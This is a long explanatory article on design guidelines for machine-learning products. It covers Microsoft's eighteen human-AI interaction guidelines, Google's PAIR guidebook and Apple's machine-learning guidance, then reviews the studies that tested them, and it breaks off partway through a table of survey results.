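# Human-AI interaction guidelines and the choice of a person's role in machine-learning decisions

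## Why do products built on machine learning need their own design guidance?

Human-AI interaction guidelines are short rules for designing products whose behaviour comes from a machine-learning model. Two examples are "Make clear what the system can do" and "Support efficient correction", from a set of eighteen that Microsoft researchers published in 2019. A designer can inspect a product to check whether it follows either one. Google, Apple and others have also published guidance. A second body of work describes how a person and a model can divide a decision. The person's role ranges from deciding with the model's advice to only monitoring what the system does.

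Both bodies of work start from a difference between machine learning and ordinary software. In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules. If a mail program has the rule "move everything from this address to that folder", it does so every time, and if it does anything else, there is a fault to find. In machine learning, developers supply examples, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a model until its results fit them. Given a new case, the model uses the patterns it picked up in training to compute an output, which may be a label, a ranking, a travel route or a page of text. This output is an inference, and some inferences are wrong even when the code has no bugs.

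*Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, a 2019 Microsoft paper by Amershi, Weld and colleagues, opens with the problem that products drawing inferences under uncertainty will often get them wrong. Users may find the resulting behaviour disruptive, confusing, offensive or even dangerous. A service that filters content by inferred importance can also hide something the user needed without the user ever learning that it was there.

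### Scores, thresholds and mistakes

An email filter shows how these mistakes happen. In Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a teaching page for developers, a model gives every message a number between 0 and 1 for the probability that it is spam. This is a confidence score, a number meant to indicate how likely an output is to be right. The mail program must either move each message to the spam folder or not, so the developer picks a threshold, the score above which the system takes a given action. If one message scores 0.99 and another 0.51, both go to the spam folder with a threshold of 0.5, but only the first does with a threshold of 0.95.

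The filter can send a legitimate message to the spam folder (a false positive) or let spam into the inbox (a false negative). Raising the threshold generally gives fewer false positives and more false negatives, and lowering it does the reverse. Google's *AI Outside In* describes moving the threshold as one of the easiest ways to adjust the mix of errors, alongside measures such as training on better data. No threshold eliminates both kinds of error unless the scores completely separate spam from legitimate mail.

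Google advises against the seemingly natural threshold of 0.5 where one kind of mistake does more harm than the other, or where one kind of case is much rarer. Its example is a mail stream in which only 0.01% of messages are spam. A million such messages contain 100 pieces of spam. A filter that caught all 100 and misfiled 1% of the other messages would put 9,999 legitimate messages in the spam folder, roughly a hundred for every piece of spam. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much a lost message harms the person waiting for it, which the model's score doesn't measure. Setting a threshold is therefore partly a design decision, even if an engineer sets it.

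All of this assumes that the model is well calibrated, meaning that its confidence scores match how often its outputs are right. If the filter is well calibrated, about 75 of every 100 messages it scores at about 0.75 are spam. If only 50 are, the scores are too high, and a developer who takes them at face value will lose more legitimate mail than planned. Good calibration does not by itself make a filter useful, though. In a mailbox where a fifth of the mail is spam, a model that gave every message a score of 0.2 would be perfectly calibrated but could not sort anything. Calibration can also be judged only over many cases, while a user is usually looking at one.

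Counts of false positives and false negatives compare a product's output with the truth, but users judge the output by what they expected. *Errors + Graceful Failure*, a chapter in a design guidebook from Google's People + AI Research (PAIR) group, gives the example of a friend's flight confirmation that creates an event in someone's calendar. The software worked as intended, but the calendar's owner regards the entry as a mistake because they neither wanted nor needed it. The guidebook calls this a context error. In a background error, the output is wrong but the user cannot tell, as when a search engine returns an incorrect result that the user has no way to recognise. Background errors are probably more worrying, because users don't complain about mistakes they haven't noticed, and a team that counts complaints will underestimate how often its product fails.

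### Being wrong and being different each time

Uncertainty and indeterminism are separate properties of these products. Uncertainty is the chance that a model's output is wrong in a given case. Indeterminism means that a system can return different results for what the user sees as the same request.

Error and inconsistency can occur separately. A spam filter that nobody updates will give the same message the same score every time, even if the score is wrong. A language model asked twice for a thank-you letter may produce two quite different letters, both good. Writers on the subject often mention indeterminism only in passing, as *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)* (2025) does when it lists "indeterministic, biased output" among the possible negative impacts of AI. The distinction matters in practice because the two problems need different remedies, and a notice that the system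 makes mistakes doesn't help someone recover yesterday's result.

Indeterminism has several sources:

- The input may differ in a way the user cannot perceive. An email classifier, in an example from Google PAIR's *Mental Models*, may use the time of day a message was sent, or its length, where a person would go by its meaning.
- Some systems learn from use, so that what a person clicked on last week changes what they get today.
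- Personalisation gives two people different results for the same request.
- Developers update the model, and the product behaves differently the next morning although the screen looks the same.
- Generative models, which produce text or images, usually involve random sampling: a language model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software draws one according to those probabilities.

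Only random sampling involves chance in an engineer's sense. In the other cases, a developer who had the exact input, the user's history and the model version could normally reproduce the result. The user has none of these, so the definition takes the user's point of view. Even specialists can easily overlook sampling. *Synthetic Heuristic Evaluation* (2025), a study of language models as critics of interfaces, notes that no earlier work on AI-generated design feedback had accounted for it.

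### Where older usability rules stop working

Interface designers have long had well-established rules. The Danish usability specialist Jakob Nielsen drew up a list with Rolf Molich in 1990 and revised it in 1994 after a statistical analysis of design projects at a telephone company's research laboratory. The list still has the same ten entries, as Nielsen (2023) recounts in *The 10 Usability Heuristics Reimagined*. Practitioners use it for heuristic evaluation, in which evaluators check an interface against a list of rules. Two of the ten rules, consistency and error prevention, fit machine learning badly.

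The consistency rule in Nielsen Norman Group's *Jakob's Ten Usability Heuristics* is that users should not have to wonder whether different words or actions mean the same thing, and that a design should follow its platform's conventions. Amershi and colleagues apply the principle to behaviour as well, which should be predictable and change as little as possible without warning, and give examples of products that cannot meet this standard. A system may react differently when the lighting or background noise changes, though to the user nothing has changed. A phone keyboard may suggest different words for the same typed text after an update to its language model. Two people may type the same query into a search engine and get different results because the engine personalises them. Such inconsistency can confuse people, erode their confidence and lead them to give up on the product. For the last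 claim, the paper draws on earlier research, including a long-term study of why people did not use a robot in their homes.

Varying outputs conflict only partly with a consistent interface, because a designer can keep a product's buttons, wording and layout stable while its outputs change. The problem grows when the layout changes too. Google PAIR describes someone who habitually opens a certain folder by clicking near the top right of a file-storage screen. When a new AI-driven layout moves the folders around, the same click opens the wrong one.

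Nielsen Norman Group considers good error messages important but says that "the best designs prevent problems from occurring in the first place". A booking form can do this by greying out dates that have already passed. The designer of the spam filter cannot do the same, because no one knows beforehand which messages it will misfile, and adjusting the threshold only reduces one kind of mistake by increasing the other. Amershi and colleagues conclude that errors are so common in such systems that the principle is hard to follow reliably. They see this as one reason there is so much research on explaining AI outputs, since explanations would let a person check a proposed action before it does any damage. But many intelligent systems are opaque, which *How to Support Users in Understanding Intelligent Systems* (2020) identifies as a further breach of established usability principles.

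In an article introducing the Microsoft guidelines to practitioners, Vorvoreanu, Amershi and Collisson (2019) wrote that classic interaction guidelines still apply to AI systems, but that accuracy, ways of failing and understandability bring new challenges. *What Users Think of Generative AI* (2026), an analysis of app-store reviews, similarly states that Nielsen's ten heuristics remain very applicable but that AI systems do not fully fit them. Ordinary software also has errors and changes with updates, so the argument for separate guidance is more specific: the older lists offer little help with mistakes that a designer can expect but cannot locate in advance.

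Designers also have trouble understanding the models they work with. *Unpacking Human-AI interactions* (2024) gives two reasons from earlier research. These are capability uncertainty, which is doubt about what a model could do at all rather than about a single output, and output complexity, which is the difficulty of working with rich outputs from large systems. Feng and McDonald (2023), in *Addressing UX Practitioners' Challenges in Designing ML Applications*, add that specialists usually build the model and describe it in technical terms far removed from its use. They asked 27 professional designers and user researchers, 20 of whom had never designed with AI, to train small image classifiers with a simple Google tool and then propose a food-diary app. Within a two-hour session, participants, including some who had never come across the published guidelines, arrived at several of the ideas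 in them. This is modest evidence that the guidelines address problems that anyone working with a model will meet. All 27 used the tool, so the study cannot show how much they would have worked out without it.

### Advice before 2019

Much of the advice is older than the products it now applies to. In the 1990s the discussion was about "agents", programs that would sort a person's mail or arrange their meetings without supervision. In *How Might People Interact with Agents*, Norman (1994) expected the main difficulties to be social. People would need to feel in control, so an agent should take no expensive or unwanted action without explicit permission, and its owner should always be able to trace and undo what it had done. Norman also worried that people would expect too much of agents. Users tend to assume that a program that recognises spoken words also understands language, and a human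 face on the screen strengthens that assumption. Kristina Höök gave similar advice in 2000. Amershi and colleagues credit both with recommending safeguards, such as verification steps and limits on a system's autonomy, and with urging designers to manage users' expectations.

In the late 1990s, researchers disagreed over whether to build agents or to work on direct manipulation, in which the user operates visible objects such as icons and menus. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research proposed combining the two, so that user and system share the initiative, and set out twelve principles for doing it. His test case was LookOut, an addition to Microsoft's Outlook mail program. LookOut analysed the message a user had just opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Depending on that estimate and on the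 benefits and drawbacks of acting, it did nothing, asked the user, or filled in an appointment without asking. If it could not identify a day and time, it opened the calendar at the most relevant day, week or month and left the rest to the user.

Amershi and colleagues count eight of Microsoft's eighteen guidelines as matching some of Horvitz's twelve principles. Some of the wording is similar, too. Horvitz wrote of "maintaining working memory of recent interactions", and the 2019 set has "Remember recent interactions". Other guidelines, such as those on social bias and on notifying users about changes, have no obvious counterpart in Horvitz's list. The team wrote a new list partly because the existing advice was hard to find. It was scattered across half a dozen research communities, often in the closing discussion of a paper about something else. Meanwhile, well-publicised failures suggested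 that designers were still struggling.

Anyone who designs a product around a model has to decide how the interface should behave, given that some outputs will be wrong and some will change from one use to the next. They also have to decide what part a person should play in the decisions the model contributes to. Hardly anyone thinks about the person's role in a spam filter, where the software decides and the user can look in the spam folder. The same arrangement would be much harder to defend for a loan or a diagnosis. *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (2024) cites several researchers who tie the choice of a person's role to uncertainty, in the broader sense of being unable to predict accurately. They suggest that greater uncertainty is more reason to keep a person in the loop, so that no decision takes effect without that person's contribution. Their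 reason is that people can cope with uncertainty through experience, intuition and rules of thumb.

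## What do the published guidelines tell designers to do?

Microsoft, Google and Apple all published guidance on designing with machine learning in May or June 2019. *A Comparative Analysis of Industry Human-AI Interaction Guidelines* (Wright, Wang and colleagues, 2020) counts 18 guidelines in Microsoft's set, 113 in Google's and 59 in Apple's. Only Microsoft's team explained in detail how it arrived at its list, so readers can also see what it left out.

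### Microsoft's eighteen guidelines

Amershi and colleagues group their guidelines by when each is likely to matter as someone uses a product. The grouping is approximate. For example, Guideline 7, on calling up a service, is listed under "When wrong", although people also wake a voice assistant when nothing has gone wrong.

| Stage | Guideline | What the designer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Initially | 1. Make clear what the system can do | Tell users what the system's abilities are |
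| Initially | 2. Make clear how well the system can do what it can do | Tell users how often to expect mistakes |
| During interaction | 3. Time services based on context | Act or interrupt at a moment that suits what the user is doing |
| During interaction | 4. Show contextually relevant information | Show what matters for the task in hand |
| During interaction | 5. Match relevant social norms | Keep to the manners that users expect in their culture and situation |
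| During interaction | 6. Mitigate social biases | Avoid words and behaviour that reinforce unfair stereotypes |
| When wrong | 7. Support efficient invocation | Let users call up the service easily when they need it |
| When wrong | 8. Support efficient dismissal | Let users ignore or close a service they don't want |
| When wrong | 9. Support efficient correction | Let users edit, refine or undo a wrong result |
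| When wrong | 10. Scope services when in doubt | Ask the user, or do less, when the user's goal is unclear |
| When wrong | 11. Make clear why the system did what it did | Give users access to an explanation |
| Over time | 12. Remember recent interactions | Keep a short-term memory that users can refer back to |
| Over time | 13. Learn from user behavior | Personalise the product from what the user does |
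| Over time | 14. Update and adapt cautiously | Limit disruption when the system's behaviour changes |
| Over time | 15. Encourage granular feedback | Let users react to particular results as they go along |
| Over time | 16. Convey the consequences of user actions | Show at once how an action will affect later results |
| Over time | 17. Provide global controls | Let users set what the system monitors and how it behaves overall |
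| Over time | 18. Notify users about changes | Tell users about new or updated abilities |

The team later asked 49 designers, researchers and other practitioners to look for examples of each guideline in 20 popular products, and published many of their comments without naming the products. A navigation app followed Guideline 1 by putting sample searches in its search bar. A voice assistant broke it by giving no indication of what commands it would accept when a participant woke it by voice.

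Guideline 4 tells designers to show information relevant to the user's current task. One shopping site violated it by recommending products related to a participant's earlier purchase of tennis balls while the participant was looking at paper towels. Guideline 13 tells designers to make systems that learn a user's habits over time. A navigation app violated it by never learning from a driver who ignored its suggested route to avoid stop-and-go traffic.

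One product can follow a guideline in one respect and break it in another. A participant counted a phone keyboard as following Guideline 6, on social bias, because it suggested both "him" and "her" when completing text. The same keyboard handled Western-sounding names correctly but did worse with what a participant called "ethnic-sounding names".

Guideline 9 is about correcting a single wrong result. If a navigation app saved the wrong parking spot, the user could drag the marker on the map. When an activity tracker miscounted steps, the user could only delete the record, not change the number. Guideline 17 is about settings that apply to every result. One email service broke it because users could only turn its importance filter on or off for all messages. When Microsoft's team tried out an early draft of the guidelines, several evaluators counted changes to settings as corrections, so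 the team added the word "global" to distinguish the two.

A music app followed both Guidelines 15 and 16. It had prominent buttons for loving or disliking a song, and tapping one brought up a message that the user would get more, or fewer, recommendations of that kind. On a social network, a participant could like things or unfollow people but said "It just sorta happens" and couldn't tell what difference those actions made.

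The comments on Guideline 11 also show a weakness in checking products by inspection, which is that the result depends partly on where the evaluator looks. One comment said that a shopping site followed the guideline because clicking "Why recommended" brought up an explanation. Another comment about the same site reads "I have no idea why this is being shown to me." The two comments may concern different pages, or one participant may have missed the link.

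### From 168 recommendations to 18 rules

The team drew on industry guidelines, recent articles about AI design and research papers. It grouped the industry advice into themes, checked a sample of AI products against them, and compared the themes with customer reviews and bug reports about Microsoft's own AI products. This produced 168 candidate recommendations. Three members of the team sorted them into 35 concepts, and the team then removed any that were too vague, too specific to one kind of product or not particular to AI. "Build trust" was too vague because nobody can design for it directly. "Establish that the bot is not human" was too specific, though that objection is weaker now that chatbots are so common. "Display output effectively" applies to any software, not just AI.

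The team wrote up the remaining twenty concepts as draft guidelines. Eleven team members then spent an hour looking for places where AI products followed or broke each draft. They chose 13 products and features to test, including email filters, photo organisers, a navigation system and a news feed. This method, called heuristic evaluation, is normally used to find faults in an interface, but the team used it mainly to find faults in the draft guidelines.

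The team merged two draft guidelines, on privacy permissions and a private mode, into Guideline 17. It dropped "be especially conservative in the beginning" and "explore vs. exploit in moderation", which concerns how often a recommender should offer something unfamiliar to learn from the user's response, instead of something it predicts the user will like. The team thought both dropped guidelines were important, but considered them decisions for the people who build the model, because they are hard to observe or design for in an interface.

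For the same reason, it left out Horvitz's principle of choosing the best action in light of costs, benefits and uncertainties. That exclusion is debatable, because users of LookOut, Horvitz's scheduling assistant, would have noticed the result of that calculation. Amershi and colleagues hope that designers and model developers will work on such questions together. For example, a designer might have the product offer several options until the model is good enough to act by itself.

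The team then rewrote the remaining drafts in a common format:

- Each guideline is a rule of action that starts with a verb and has about three to ten words.
- A one-sentence description accompanies it and clears up ambiguities.
- It contains no conjunctions, so that a designer can tell clearly whether an interface follows or breaks it.

Because the format bans conjunctions, the team split "allow efficient invocation, correction, and dismissal" into Guidelines 7, 8 and 9. They also split "Set appropriate expectations" into Guidelines 1 and 2. The team deliberately chose guidelines that someone could easily check by inspecting an interface, although the format does not require this. The final list departs slightly from the format: Guideline 2 has twelve words, and Guideline 14, "Update and adapt cautiously", contains a conjunction.

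These cuts and splits left 18 guidelines. After the study with practitioners, the team reworded nine that participants had misread or confused with one another. "Maintain working memory" became "Remember recent interactions", apparently because people took "memory" to mean learning over a long period.

Two more of the dropped drafts, "informing the user when to take control" and "fallback to a human where appropriate", concern a person's role in a decision. Evaluators found few examples of either, and the team treated both as instances of Guideline 10. But the final text of Guideline 10 is about uncertainty over the user's goals. A request can be perfectly clear, such as for a diagnosis from a scan, while the system is still unsure of the answer. As worded, none of the 18 guidelines tells designers to have the system warn a person to take over or pass a case to someone else. A person can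 still call up, dismiss, correct and configure the system, but mostly on their own initiative.

The choice of products probably explains much of this. An email filter or a photo organiser has no second person who could take over, and little harm results if nobody does. Evaluators looking at loan decisions might well have found more examples. Amershi and colleagues acknowledge that semi-autonomous vehicles, robot-assisted surgery and financial systems may need specialised guidelines, and that a product could follow every guideline and still seriously affect people's lives or livelihoods.

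In 2026, Microsoft's website still presented the 18 guidelines of Amershi and colleagues, along with a workbook for deciding which to apply and a library of design patterns. One pattern for Guideline 1 is an introduction of at most one sentence that users can understand within ten seconds.

### Google's guidebook

Microsoft's list is for a product that already has AI in it. Google PAIR's *People + AI Guidebook* (2019) starts earlier, with the decision to use AI at all. Its recommendations draw on more than a hundred people at Google and elsewhere in the industry, and on academic research. Google PAIR wrote the first edition for product managers and user experience (UX) professionals, who study how people use products and design them accordingly. The six chapters, as Google PAIR's *Chapters* (2019) outlines them, follow the development of a product:

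- User Needs + Defining Success: make sure that AI gives users something of unique value.
- Data Collection + Evaluation: decide what data the product needs, obtain them and tune the model.
- Mental Models: introduce users to the system and prepare them for changes in it over time.
- Explainability + Trust: explain the system, and decide whether, when and how to show its confidence.
- Feedback + Control: give users ways to respond to the system and to control it.
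- Errors + Graceful Failure: identify errors, including context errors, and tell users what they can do next.

Google's *Building Trusted AI Products with the PAIR Guidebook*, a tutorial for developers, covers whether to use AI at all, which Microsoft's list does not. It recommends AI for work such as personal recommendations, forecasts and image recognition. Fixed rules may be better if the product has to stay predictable, or if people need complete transparency or don't want a task automated. By that standard, someone who needs every message from their bank in one folder is better off with an ordinary mail rule than with a model.

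The guidebook comes with materials for a two-day workshop in which a team reviews its own product. In one exercise, the team lists the errors the product makes or might make, then plans how to prevent and respond to them. In another, it looks for places where users might trust the system too much or too little. A third exercise, on controls, comes closest to the question of a person's role. Google PAIR's *Workshop Facilitator’s Guide* describes automation as a spectrum and has teams match the amount of user control to the stakes of what the system does. Microsoft's Guideline 17 calls for controls but doesn't mention stakes. The controls exercise takes only half an hour, and each team must judge for itself how much control is enough.

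The six-chapter edition was last updated on 18 May 2021, when it already had short design patterns to introduce the longer chapters. Google appears to have revised the material since. Its 2024 conference session *People-centered AI* refers to the "recently updated" guidebook and applies it to generative products. Design Principles FTW's *Principles for AI design by PAIR* (2025), a page in an independent collection of design principles, attributes five principles to the guidebook. Under the first, "Design for the appropriate level of user autonomy", designers should find out when people are willing to delegate a task, how they can control the system while it works, and when to leave control entirely with them. This principle comes much closer to addressing the choice of a person's role than any of Microsoft's 18 guidelines.

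### Apple's machine-learning guidance

Apple writes for people who develop apps for its own devices. Wright and colleagues describe its guidance as "practitioner knowledge", because it contains no references or data and seems to come entirely from design principles inside the company. It begins with the role of machine learning in an app. "Role" in this case means what the model does for the app, and not what a person does in a decision. Apple's *Defining the role of machine learning in your app* makes five distinctions:

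- Critical or complementary: Face ID, which unlocks a phone by recognising its owner's face, cannot work without machine learning. A keyboard still works without suggested words, so people may forgive poor suggestions.
- Private or public: a health app that wrongly recommends a visit to the doctor causes anxiety and may lose the user's trust. A music app that recommends the wrong artist does little harm.
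- Proactive or reactive: a phone may suggest a shortcut that nobody asked for, or suggest words in response to typing. People may have less patience with poor results they did not request.
- Visible or invisible: users see the words a keyboard suggests, but many don't know that it also adjusts the touch area of each key to the way they type. They can hardly judge a feature they are unaware of, or give feedback on it.
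- Dynamic or static: Face ID adapts as its owner's face changes, while object recognition in Apple's Photos app improves only with a new version of the operating system.

These distinctions help a developer work out where mistakes will matter most. Accuracy is more important in a feature that is critical, uses sensitive data or acts without a request. Apple does not say how accurate such a feature has to be. The distinctions can also conflict, as with word suggestions, which are complementary but use what someone types, which may be very private.

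The rest of the guidance covers inputs (what an app learns from people) and outputs (the results it shows them). Feedback is one kind of input. Apple's *Explicit feedback* defines the term as information people provide when the app specifically asks for it, while Apple's *Implicit feedback* covers what an app can learn from ordinary use. Marking an item as a favourite is implicit feedback because people do it for their own convenience, not to instruct the app.

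Apple's single-page version of the guidance, *Machine learning*, advises developers to ask for explicit feedback only when they need it, because answering is extra work. Implicit feedback requires no extra work from the user but is easier to misread. Someone who looks at a photo, sends it to a friend and adds it to a shared album does not necessarily like it. Apple therefore recommends combining several signals. It also warns that an app that keeps suggesting what people already choose may serve them well at first but less well later, because it gives them little encouragement to explore.

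Another kind of input is what Apple calls calibration, a step in which people supply information before a feature can work, such as the face scan that sets up Face ID. The term here is unrelated to confidence scores. Apple advises developers to avoid this step if the feature can work without it, and otherwise to ask for as little as possible, preferably only once, and to let people cancel at any time.

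The last kind of input is a correction. In the example from Apple's *Corrections*, a user dislikes how an app has automatically cropped a photo and crops it again. Apple prefers guided corrections, such as a list of alternative transcriptions of the user's speech, because choosing from a list takes less effort. It tells developers never to rely on corrections to make up for poor results, since people are likely to abandon a feature if doing the task themselves seems easier. Microsoft's Guideline 9 doesn't include this warning, so a product with an excellent editing screen could pass it even if users had to edit almost everything.

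Apple divides outputs into mistakes, multiple options, confidence, attribution and limitations. The remedy for a mistake should match its consequences, because a poor word suggestion is annoying but a bad travel route can make someone miss a flight. An attribution tells people the basis for a result without explaining how the model works. In Apple's example, a book app shows "Because you've read mysteries" next to a suggested thriller. Apple's *Limitations* separates what a feature cannot do at all from what it cannot do well, which is close to the difference between Microsoft's Guidelines 1 and 2. Users who expect Face ID to work from every angle may mistake a limitation for a defect.

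In October 2026, Apple's *Human Interface Guidelines* listed separate pages for machine learning and generative AI. The machine-learning page covers the roles, inputs and outputs, and most of its examples are predictive features such as recognition and recommendations.

### Where the three sets agree and differ

All three companies advise designers to tell people what a system can and cannot do, make its mistakes easy to recover from, learn from feedback and give some explanation of why a result appeared. To compare the sets, Wright and colleagues split them into single statements and sorted these into twelve categories. The largest were user feedback and personalisation (32 statements), errors (26) and users' expectations (24). Advice on interfaces and on running a finished system dominated all three sets in roughly equal proportions.

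| | Microsoft | Google | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main readers | Designers | UX professionals and product managers | App developers |
| Arrangement | Stages of use | Topics in product development | Role of machine learning, inputs, outputs |
| Basis | Published and internal advice, then trials by practitioners | Product teams, outside experts, research | Apple's own design principles |
| Distinctive emphasis | Users' expectations | Training and data | Set-up by the user, confidence, multiple options |

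Google gave far more space than the others to training models and collecting data. Only Apple covered calibration, as it defines the term, with six guidelines. Microsoft put nearly 40% of its emphasis on users' expectations, which amounts to about seven of its 18 guidelines.

The percentages in this comparison are rough. Moving one guideline to another category changes Microsoft's distribution by more than five percentage points and Google's by less than one. Some of the sorting is also doubtful. Wright and colleagues put "Show contextually relevant information" under explainability, though a product can follow that guideline by listing local showtimes for a film, without explaining anything about the system. The published totals don't match either. The three companies' guidelines add up to 190, the paper refers to 194 statements, and the figures for the twelve categories add up to 176. The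 contrasts over training data and Apple's calibration are large enough to hold despite these problems, but smaller differences may not be.

Wright and colleagues suggest that each company's methods and culture explain its emphasis. In their account, academic researchers at Microsoft focus on users' expectations, engineers at Google on the model, and Apple on a smooth experience. This is plausible, but there is no way to separate the effect of a company's method from the effect of its products or readers with only one set of guidelines from each company. They also warn that a few very large companies control these guidelines and may have their own reasons for stressing some aspects of AI over others.

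Companies can cover the same topic but give different advice on it, which a count of topics doesn't show. The music app with prominent love and dislike buttons did well under Microsoft's Guideline 15, but it goes against Apple's advice in two ways. Apple tells developers not to ask for both positive and negative feedback, because good suggestions need no response. It also advises against the word "dislike", because it doesn't tell people what will happen when they choose it.

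The guidelines also differ on explanations. Microsoft's Guideline 11 states no exceptions, whereas Apple lets developers decide whether attributions are worth including and warns that a wrong one makes the original mistake worse. Amershi and colleagues do recognise exceptions, but only in their discussion, so designers who read just the list of 18 guidelines won't see them. For example, if a search engine fully explained its rankings, web page owners could use the information to manipulate those rankings.

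None of the companies gives fairness much attention. Wright and colleagues found only seven statements on it across the three sets of guidelines, many of them as general as "Commit to fairness", and attributed this to a lack of widely adopted techniques.

In most of Microsoft's and Apple's examples, the person using the product is also the person a mistake affects. Someone who gets a bad song recommendation can skip the song, and someone whose photo is badly cropped can crop it again. But when a loan officer works with a model, a wrong refusal harms the applicant, who may never see the screen where the officer could have corrected it.

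## What evidence stands behind the guidelines?

Most of the published evidence concerns Microsoft's 18 guidelines. Researchers have asked designers to look for them in existing products and members of the public to choose between a product that follows a guideline and one that breaks it. The evidence on Google's guidebook comes from interviews with people who use it, and Apple published no data with its guidance. Employees of Microsoft or Google co-wrote all the main studies, so the companies were largely testing their own advice.

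### Relevance and clarity

Amershi and colleagues tested with 49 practitioners whether the guidelines apply to many kinds of AI and whether designers understand them. They started from 13 rankings of apps, programs and websites in the United States, sorted the products into ten categories such as email and navigation, and chose two from each category. Two of the 20 were Microsoft's own. Each participant examined one feature of one product, such as route planning or step counting, in a task meant to take about an hour. For every guideline, participants decided whether it applied to the feature, looked for examples of the feature following or breaking it, and rated each example on a five-point scale.

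The team collected 785 judgements. Participants gave 313 examples of products following a guideline and 277 of products breaking one. They rated another 89 examples as midway between the two, and said in 106 cases that the guideline did not apply. These were some of the most widely used products in the country, so a product can evidently break the guidelines and still succeed.

The totals depend partly on how the team cleaned the data. The team discarded 73 "does not apply" answers that participants had given only because they could not find an example. It counted another 20 as violations because that is what the participants' explanations described. Both decisions are reasonable, but without them there would have been nearly twice as many "does not apply" answers. The 73 discarded answers also show that participants often could not tell by inspecting a product whether it followed a guideline,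 although the team had chosen guidelines that it thought people could check that way.

Participants found examples of almost every guideline in every product category. The exceptions were Guideline 10 (doing less when the user's goal is unclear), which nobody observed in the social networks, and Guideline 14 (adapting cautiously), which nobody observed in the activity trackers. Some participants said they could not judge these guidelines in a single session or without knowing how the system worked. In an hour with a product, an evaluator has little chance to see how it handles an unclear goal, and even less to see how it changes after an update.

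Products often followed Guidelines 1 (show what the system can do), 4 (show relevant information) and 12 (remember recent interactions). Amershi and colleagues attribute this partly to existing techniques, such as detecting a user's location or keeping a list of recent destinations, which make some of these guidelines easy to follow.

Violations clearly outnumbered examples of compliance for Guidelines 2, 11 and 17. Under Guideline 2, designers should make clear how often the system makes mistakes, but one navigation app gave arrival times without indicating how accurate they were. Under Guideline 11, they should provide explanations, but the same app called a route the best without giving the criteria, and an email service listed the factors that affected a message's importance but not how much each one counted. The number of violations of Guideline 11 is surprising given how much research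 there is on explaining AI outputs, though a designer may have good reasons to leave an explanation out.

Guidelines 3, 5 and 6 had the most "does not apply" answers. Guideline 3, on timing, is barely relevant to a search engine that acts only when someone types a query. But participants disagreed about whether Guidelines 5 and 6, on social norms and social biases, applied to the same kinds of product. One saw no possible bias in a navigation app's information. Another, reviewing the same kind of product, pointed out that users could not set their own walking speed and that the product assumed they were healthy. One participant found nothing in a voice assistant that could reinforce a bias, while another objected that its default female voice reinforced the idea that a secretary is a woman.

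These two guidelines also received the lowest ratings for clarity. Some participants found it hard to imagine social norms other than their own, and one asked, "Who defines what is undesirable and unfair?" Amershi and colleagues suggest using a more diverse group of evaluators, or giving designers training and tools for recognising bias. Either could help, but if only one person checks a product against the list, the team has little reason to trust a finding that it violates neither guideline.

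Participants also confused one guideline with another in 56 cases, including eight where they confused Guideline 1 with Guideline 11 and five where they confused it with Guideline 2. After rewording nine guidelines, the team asked 11 experienced designers, researchers and planners from the same company to compare the old and new versions. A majority preferred the new wording of each guideline except 15. The team kept that revision anyway because it made the guideline easier to distinguish from Guideline 17.

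Ten of the 11 experts agreed that Guidelines 1 and 2 mean different things, but five still found them hard to tell apart. Guideline 1 covers what a system can do, and Guideline 2 covers how well it does it. The difference matters a great deal when outputs may be wrong. For example, a transcription feature may handle Scottish accents but still get one word in five wrong. A designer who merges the two guidelines could list the feature's abilities on a welcome screen, say nothing about its errors, and believe they had followed both.

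Amershi and colleagues recruited the 49 participants through mailing lists at one large software company, although 11 were interns from universities in various countries. They argue that a company's values are unlikely to affect whether someone finds a sentence clear or an example convincing. That is a fair defence for questions of wording, but it helps less in judging whether the list is complete, because the form asked for examples of the 18 guidelines and not for problems that none of them covers. The study tested relevance only by whether people could find examples. It did not test whether users are better off when a product follows a guideline.

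### What people prefer

Li, Vorvoreanu and colleagues (2023) addressed part of that question in *Assessing Human-AI Interaction Early through Factorial Surveys*. Two of the four researchers, Vorvoreanu and Amershi, had also worked on the guidelines. The team ran 18 factorial surveys, one for each guideline, in which people read short descriptions that differed in chosen features and then rated them. Building two versions of real products would have cost far more, and the team would have had to make the AI fail on demand.

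The survey on Guideline 1 described a presentation program that coaches people as they rehearse a talk. The compliant version stated that it would give feedback on speaking speed, filler words and inappropriate language. The other version stated only that it would help improve the user's presentation style. To keep brand loyalty from influencing responses, the researchers called the two products Kelso and Ione and swapped the names at random. The swapping proved useful, because several participants said they liked the name Kelso.

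Each survey had a two-by-two design. Everyone read about both products, one that followed the guideline and one that broke it. Some participants read that both products made mistakes but worked well "most of the time", and the rest read that both worked well only "sometimes". The design could therefore show whether following a guideline makes more difference when the model is poor. Participants rated each product on 13 measures, including trust, usefulness and how much in control they would feel. They then chose the one they would rather use and explained why.

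The researchers recruited 1,300 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Two of the 18 surveys failed a manipulation check, which tests whether participants noticed the difference the researchers meant to create. Of the 1,155 people in the other 16 surveys, 1,043 had read the descriptions carefully enough to be included, and 904 of these (87%) preferred the product that followed the guideline.

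One of the two failures was for Guideline 2, where one product introduced its suggestions with "Here are designs you might like" and the other with "Here are designs you will like". Of 60 attentive readers, 22 saw no difference, and another 20 noticed the changed word but didn't take it as a sign of how well the product worked. In the 2019 study, a practitioner had given a music app's "we think you'll like" as a clear example of following Guideline 2. If most people miss what such wording implies, a designer can satisfy an evaluator without telling users anything about the system's mistakes. The failure also means the surveys provide no evidence on the guideline that deals most directly with uncertainty.

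The survey on Guideline 16, about showing the consequences of a user's actions, failed because the product that was supposed to break the guideline didn't really break it. That product's like and dislike buttons briefly changed colour when clicked, while the other product displayed a message. Of 62 participants, 47 pointed out that the colour change was also a response, and 17 preferred it to the message.

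The last column of the table below gives the largest effect size that Li and colleagues quote in discussing each survey. The measure, generalised eta-squared, estimates how much of the variation in people's ratings comes from whether the product followed the guideline. They treat values under 0.02 as negligible, 0.02 to 0.13 as small, 0.13 to 0.26 as medium, and 0.26 or more as large.

| Guideline | What the compliant product did | Preferred it | Effect on ratings |
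|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Listed what a presentation coach gives feedback on | 86% | Performance, 0.02 |
| 3 | Held back email notifications when the user was busy | 81% | Control, 0.16 |
| 4 | Defined acronyms as the user's workplace uses them | 61% | All negligible |
| 5 | Suggested edits politely instead of bluntly | 74% | Security, 0.02 |
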